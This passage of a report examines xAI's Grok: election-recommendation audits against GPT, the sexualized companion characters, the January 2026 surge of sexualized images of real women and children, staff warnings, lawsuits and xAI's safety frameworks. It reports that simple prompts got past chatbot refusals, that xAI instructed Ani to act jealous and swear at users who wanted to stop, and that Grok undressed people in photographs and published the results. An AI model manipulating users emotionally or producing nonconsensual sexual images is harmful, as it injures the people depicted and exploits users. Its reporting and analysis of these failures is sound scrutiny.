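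The models also researched the candidates differently, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). Grok cited a conservative Christian voter guide in 39 percent of its answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23 percent and X in 41 percent. It also cited nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. Grok searched more often for immigration, taxes, energy and crime, while GPT searched more often for health care and abortion. GPT relied mainly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and sometimes researched the Democrat in more depth and skipped the Republican altogether. Grok compared both candidates more often, and was more likely to choose the Democrat when the Republican was involved in a major controversy.

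Convovo then ran a pilot of 30 races with search turned off. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and refused to choose in the other five. Grok refused in 27 races and chose the Democrat in three. Parikh interprets this to mean that GPT's choice is largely built into its weights during training, while Grok's depends mostly on what it searches for and which sources it finds.

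He is probably right about GPT. The evidence for Grok is weaker, because a refusal doesn't show a preference and three picks are too few to establish one. The larger run turned off search but also listed the candidates' names and parties, so, as 林 points out, it changed two things at once. The search results also depend on the model, because Grok selects what to look up, and its training or instructions may lead it to search for crime instead of health care.

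It is also uncertain what instructions Grok received. Convovo wrote no system prompt of its own, yet every request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens, or pieces of text, which the researchers could neither read nor remove. This text, which would be several hundred words long, may contain political guidance or only routine directions for using tools such as search. If xAI was already adding text like this in 2025, the version that the Times tested without a prompt also received some instructions.

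OpenAI objected that the API test does not represent what people experience in ChatGPT, which it says is objective by default in political conversations. The objection has some force because both companies' consumer apps refused to answer Convovo's question, although Parikh said that simple prompts got past the refusals and produced similar recommendations. In another audit, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 American users put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the vote. Of 576 answers to questions about voting, 2 contained an outright recommendation. However, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations moved answers slightly toward the user's own party, mostly through what they emphasized, so the absence of explicit advice does not prove neutrality.

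### Other audits of Grok's slant

Other tests do not show a consistent Republican bias. *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots*, a complaint published by the conservative site PJ Media on November 4, 2025, describes a screenshot in which Grok filled in a Virginia sample ballot with a straight Democratic ticket. When PJ Media gave Grok part of a California ballot, it recommended Governor Gavin Newsom's redistricting measure. A few ballots are weak evidence, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that xAI had fixed Grok's politics in July.

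*LLMs as voting advice machines* tested models by describing a voter, such as one who was socially and economically conservative, and asking whom that voter should support. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended Democrats in 45 percent of its answers and Republicans in 48.3 percent. It refused in 6.7 percent, the lowest rate of any model, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused in 91.7 percent. Grok's nearly even split is compatible with Convovo's result, even ignoring that the two tests used different versions of Grok. Grok may simply match the voter's values to a party when the user supplies them, and a slant may be more likely to appear when the question leaves them out.

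The phrasing of a question may also affect which sources Grok consults. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models searched for and cited when voters asked about that year's Senate races, and found that Grok drew heavily on The New York Times. Convovo had recorded almost the opposite mix of sources a few weeks earlier. Grok may turn to voter guides and endorsements, many of them partisan, when asked for a single name, and to news reports when asked for information.

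A political lean in a chatbot's answers does not necessarily reflect its developer's intent, as an experiment on Japan's general election of February 2026 shows. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Grok, invented voter profiles with different policy views and collected 36,300 answers about which party to support. The models overwhelmingly sent profiles with left-leaning views to the Japanese Communist Party, though nobody supposes that Musk wanted Grok to favor it. According to Stanford APARC, the university's Asia-Pacific research center, the researchers attribute the result to the information the models could access and say that retrieval may shape voting advice as much as training does.

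## Sexualized companions and images, and what they show about xAI's safeguards

xAI called Grok's antisemitic posts a malfunction, but it introduced sexual content deliberately. In July 2025, the month of the "MechaHitler" posts, the company added two flirtatious animated characters to the Grok app. Five months later it gave everyone on X a tool for editing photographs, and users asked Grok to undress the people in them.

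### The companions

Ani is a blond, anime-style woman of 22 in a gothic dress, and Valentine is a man of about 27 with a vaguely British accent. Conger wrote about them that October in an article that the Australian site The Nightly reprinted as *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*. They work somewhat like a game, in which users collect points for long conversations and can strip Ani down to lingerie at higher levels. The only age check Conger describes is a birth year that the user types in.

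She interviewed people who used the companions regularly. Vivian, who talked to Valentine every day, said he had made her happier and more creative. Diego Garrido wanted to help Musk improve the product and shared feedback in a group chat with xAI employees. Carlos regretted his sexual conversations with Ani. He said that when he told her he was married and wanted to stop, she swore at him and acted jealous.

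A few willing interviewees can't show how common such experiences are, but later evidence supports Carlos's account and shows that Ani was following xAI's instructions. In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin of The Washington Post quote those instructions, which they found in the source code of Grok's website. xAI told Ani "You are EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and directed her to shout expletives when jealous.

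Conger compared this with the limits at other companies. OpenAI and Meta had avoided making chatbots for sexual conversation, though users sometimes got around their restrictions. Replika, which sells customizable companions, stopped offering erotic chat to new users in 2023 after Italian regulators asked whether minors could access it. Nomi AI lets adults design romantic partners but blocks extreme material. Unlike the larger companies, xAI allowed sexual content, and it designed the explicit characters itself, which the smaller companies did not do.

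Conger also quoted defenders of the technology. Nomi's founder, Alex Cardinell, said that many of his users were divorced or widowed and that a chatbot could be a safer way to explore desire than meeting someone. Musk predicted that the companions would raise the birth rate. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticizes the industry, argued that companies offer companions because emotional attachment keeps people using a product. xAI did not answer Conger's questions about its safeguards.

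### How many sexualized images Grok posted

On December 31, 2025, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Requests to Grok's X account then soared. Users asked it to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) measured the surge in their January 22 article, which also ran as *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Using data from the analytics company Tweet Binder, they found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before. Their chart shows a peak of nearly 600,000 images a day.

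Musk's post probably drew many people to the feature. But xAI had opened the editing tool to all X users that same month, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much of the increase his post caused.

The reporters then screened 525,000 images from January 1 through 7, about 12 percent of the total. One AI model identified images of women, and another classified images as sexual or not. The article links to Grounding DINO, which finds objects matching a written description, and to OpenAI's moderation tool. The reporters checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 percent of the posts probably contained sexualized images of women.

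The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, published a separate estimate the same day.

| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 31 to January 8 | December 29 to January 8 |
| Images Grok posted | More than 4.4 million | About 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 from January 1 to 7 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| People counted | Women | Men, women and children |
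| Test for "sexualized" | A model judged the image sexual | Sexual pose or situation, underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or sexual fluids |
| Share sexualized | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's figures, from which its total works out at about 4.62 million images. The estimates are then simple multiplication:

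- The Times: 0.41 × 4.4 million ≈ 1.8 million
- CCDH, all sexualized images: (12,995 ÷ 20,000) × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million
- CCDH, sexualized images of children: (101 ÷ 20,000) × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

The two totals differ by 1.2 million, mostly because the Times's share was 41 percent and CCDH's was 65 percent. CCDH's two extra days explain little of the gap, since applying the Times's 41 percent to CCDH's larger overall number of images would give 1.9 million.

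A third count helps explain the gap. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the nonprofit AI Forensics, found that 53 percent of some 20,000 Grok images showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. Together, these figures suggest that about 43 percent of the images showed women in minimal clothing, which is close to the Times's figure. If women made up the same share of CCDH's sexualized images, they would account for about 53 percent of its sample, and CCDH's inclusion of men and children would explain roughly half of the gap. CCDH's broader definition probably explains most of the other half, since it includes ordinary swimsuit pictures that the Times's model might not have counted. The Times also meant its figure to be conservative.

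CCDH's sample was large enough that chance should move its 65 percent by less than one point either way. Mistakes in sorting the images matter more. The security news site Red Hot Cyber reports that CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had an F1 score of 95 percent. F1 is defined as

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of images that the model flags correctly, FP the number it flags wrongly and FN the number it misses. If that score applies to the sexualized category and every error went the same way, the true share would be as low as 59 percent or as high as 72 percent. Even the lower figure means 2.7 million images.

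The estimate for children is much less precise because it rests on 101 pictures. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH staff confirmed by hand that the subjects were clearly minors, so young-looking adults are unlikely to have inflated the number, though the model may have missed some children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29 percent of the 101 pictures were still on X on January 15.

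None of the counts measures consent. CCDH didn't look at users' requests, as Engadget pointed out, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with invented figures and with people who, like Musk, were happy to be shown in a bikini. Conger and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the "burst of nonconsensual images" exceeded the collections on other websites. Their examples make clear that many women had not consented, but their method can't show how many. They compared Grok's output with Mr. Deepfakes, a defunct forum that hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak. Grok's count was forty times larger, a wide enough margin to allow for the difference between videos and still images.

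### What xAI restricted

X first acted on January 8, when it limited image creation through Grok's account to users who paid for certain premium features. The number of images fell sharply. About a week later X announced that nobody could ask the account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most bikini requests but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

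Neither restriction covered Grok's app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that xAI had promised to block sexual images of real people in the app wherever they were illegal, and that users in the United States could still make them after the announcement. Musk said Grok's operating principle was to obey the law of each country or state, which makes the protection of the person in the photograph depend on where the user is.

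Counts of X posts miss whatever people make with Grok in private. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that works to remove child abuse material, reported in *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) that it had found topless pictures of underage girls on a dark web forum. Forum users said they had made the pictures with Grok. There is only their word for this, but the images appeared more extreme than those then known from X.

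### Warnings from staff

Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, and their reporting suggests the companies had good reason to expect trouble. In the spring of 2025, xAI asked staff helping to train Grok to sign a waiver acknowledging that they would see sexual and violent material. The waiver alone is weak evidence of this, because people who teach a model to refuse requests for such material also have to read those requests.

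A change in xAI's rules for reviewers is more telling. Three people said xAI had originally told reviewers to skip sexual content so that Grok would not learn to produce it, and two said this had changed by the summer. From that spring onward, one worker who dealt with the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. This is one person's recollection, but it dates the problem to more than half a year before the January scandal.

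Two people told the Post that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X normally caught abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known images, which doesn't work for a picture that Grok has just created. The safety staff also had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. xAI's own AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, according to two people, while OpenAI had dozens of staff doing similar work. Three senior employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behavior announced in early December that they were leaving.

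Many of these sources spoke anonymously, and former employees may bear grudges. But the Post obtained a copy of the waiver and verified the companions' code, and Musk, X and xAI did not respond to its detailed questions. Two sources said that Musk had promoted a new measure of success called "user active seconds", which fits Carlton's explanation of the companions. After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs.

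### The lawsuits and xAI's defense

Officials reacted quickly. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease and desist letter in January, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. Dozens of attorneys general also wrote jointly to the company, and the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* lists their demands, including that X let all users decide whether Grok may edit their content. Stempel (2026), in *Baltimore sues Elon Musk's xAI over Grok sexual 'deepfakes'*, reported that the city sued in March. Baltimore's lawyers said it was the largest city to sue xAI over deepfakes.

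Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, 2026, under their consumer protection laws. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports Virginia's allegation that the companies removed standard safeguards to promote a "lagging product". The state also alleges that Grok's published system prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. Anyone can check the claim about the prompt against the published text, but the claim about motive will need internal evidence. Both suits draw heavily on journalists' investigations, as Rankin notes, so they do not independently confirm what Conger and others reported.

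New Mexico's 83-page complaint, which Willis (2026) covered in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*, followed on December 1 and names Musk personally. The state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualized images of New Mexicans, some of them children, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026). It also alleges that the defendants ignored repeated warnings from employees, testers and users, and it seeks $5,000 for each willful violation. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's announcement gives no dates for the warnings. The dates could matter because a warning before December 2025 would be far stronger evidence that xAI knew what its tool would do.

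In California, a group of women has brought a proposed class action against xAI over sexual deepfakes of themselves. A federal judge let them remain anonymous, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that xAI also failed to get the case paused or moved to Texas. Neither ruling decides whether xAI is liable. A newer proposed class action alleges that xAI reused Grok's abusive images as training data, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

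The company denies tolerating any of this, and its terms of service forbid undressing real people. In November SpaceXSI, as xAI was by then called, described sexual content involving minors as "abhorrent" and said it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. In July 2026, xAI had sued a Grok user whom it accused of making abuse images. In the filing, which Masnick and Bode quote in *Grok stories*, xAI said that so far that year it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, leading to at least 244 arrests.

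The principle behind this defense is reasonable, and even Masnick, who mocks the lawsuit, has long argued that the law should hold users, not platforms, responsible for what they do with a tool. But Grok made these pictures and published them from its own account, which is different from hosting what a user uploads. The phrase "bad actors" also suggests people who defeated a safeguard, when in January a plain public request was often enough. Some plaintiffs also dispute the quality of xAI's reports. One woman alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make thousands of abuse images from a childhood photograph of her, and that xAI's report included only the original photograph.

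xAI has gone to court to defend its position elsewhere. It sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudify" apps, and Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) concedes that the law has real problems because it is not narrowly drafted. It also sued Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children and a subject of Grok's images. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports its argument that she broke the terms of service by suing in New York instead of Texas. Investors have had notice of the risk since May 2026, when SpaceX warned in its stock filing of extensive regulatory exposure through xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

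### The written policy and an outside grade

xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, which xAI (2025) updated that August, covers two kinds of danger, malicious use and loss of control over a model. The successor that xAI dated December 31, the day Musk posted his bikini picture, keeps the same two. Undressing strangers is malicious in any ordinary sense. But in its current *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, effective June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) explains malicious use mainly in terms of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and adds large-scale manipulation as a further risk. Sexual images of real people are not among its four main risk areas, though xAI reserves the right to add others.

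This is less damning than it may sound, because frameworks of this kind are meant for catastrophes, and xAI took its categories from a European Union code of practice. A company can cover image abuse in other rules, as xAI does in its terms of service.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies on both their safety frameworks and their records. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger control of advanced AI, had seven experts assess nine companies for the July edition. xAI received an F overall and fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers gave its framework a D. They found some of its threat analysis useful, but saw no person or body with clear authority to act when a model crosses a danger threshold, which left the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They gave xAI an F on current harms and cited the sexualized images.

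The grades have limits. No company did better than a C+, xAI did not return the institute's questionnaire, and the evidence ended on June 3, before the current framework took effect. The F for current harms also rests partly on public reports of the January images, so it is a judgment about those events rather than new evidence of them.

The new framework allows xAI to shut a system down temporarily if leaving it running would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk. In January Grok's output was public and xAI already claimed to monitor it in real time, yet eight days passed before the first restriction. The number of images then dropped at once, so xAI evidently had the technical means to reduce it. The delay probably happened because someone decided to wait or because no one had the authority to act.
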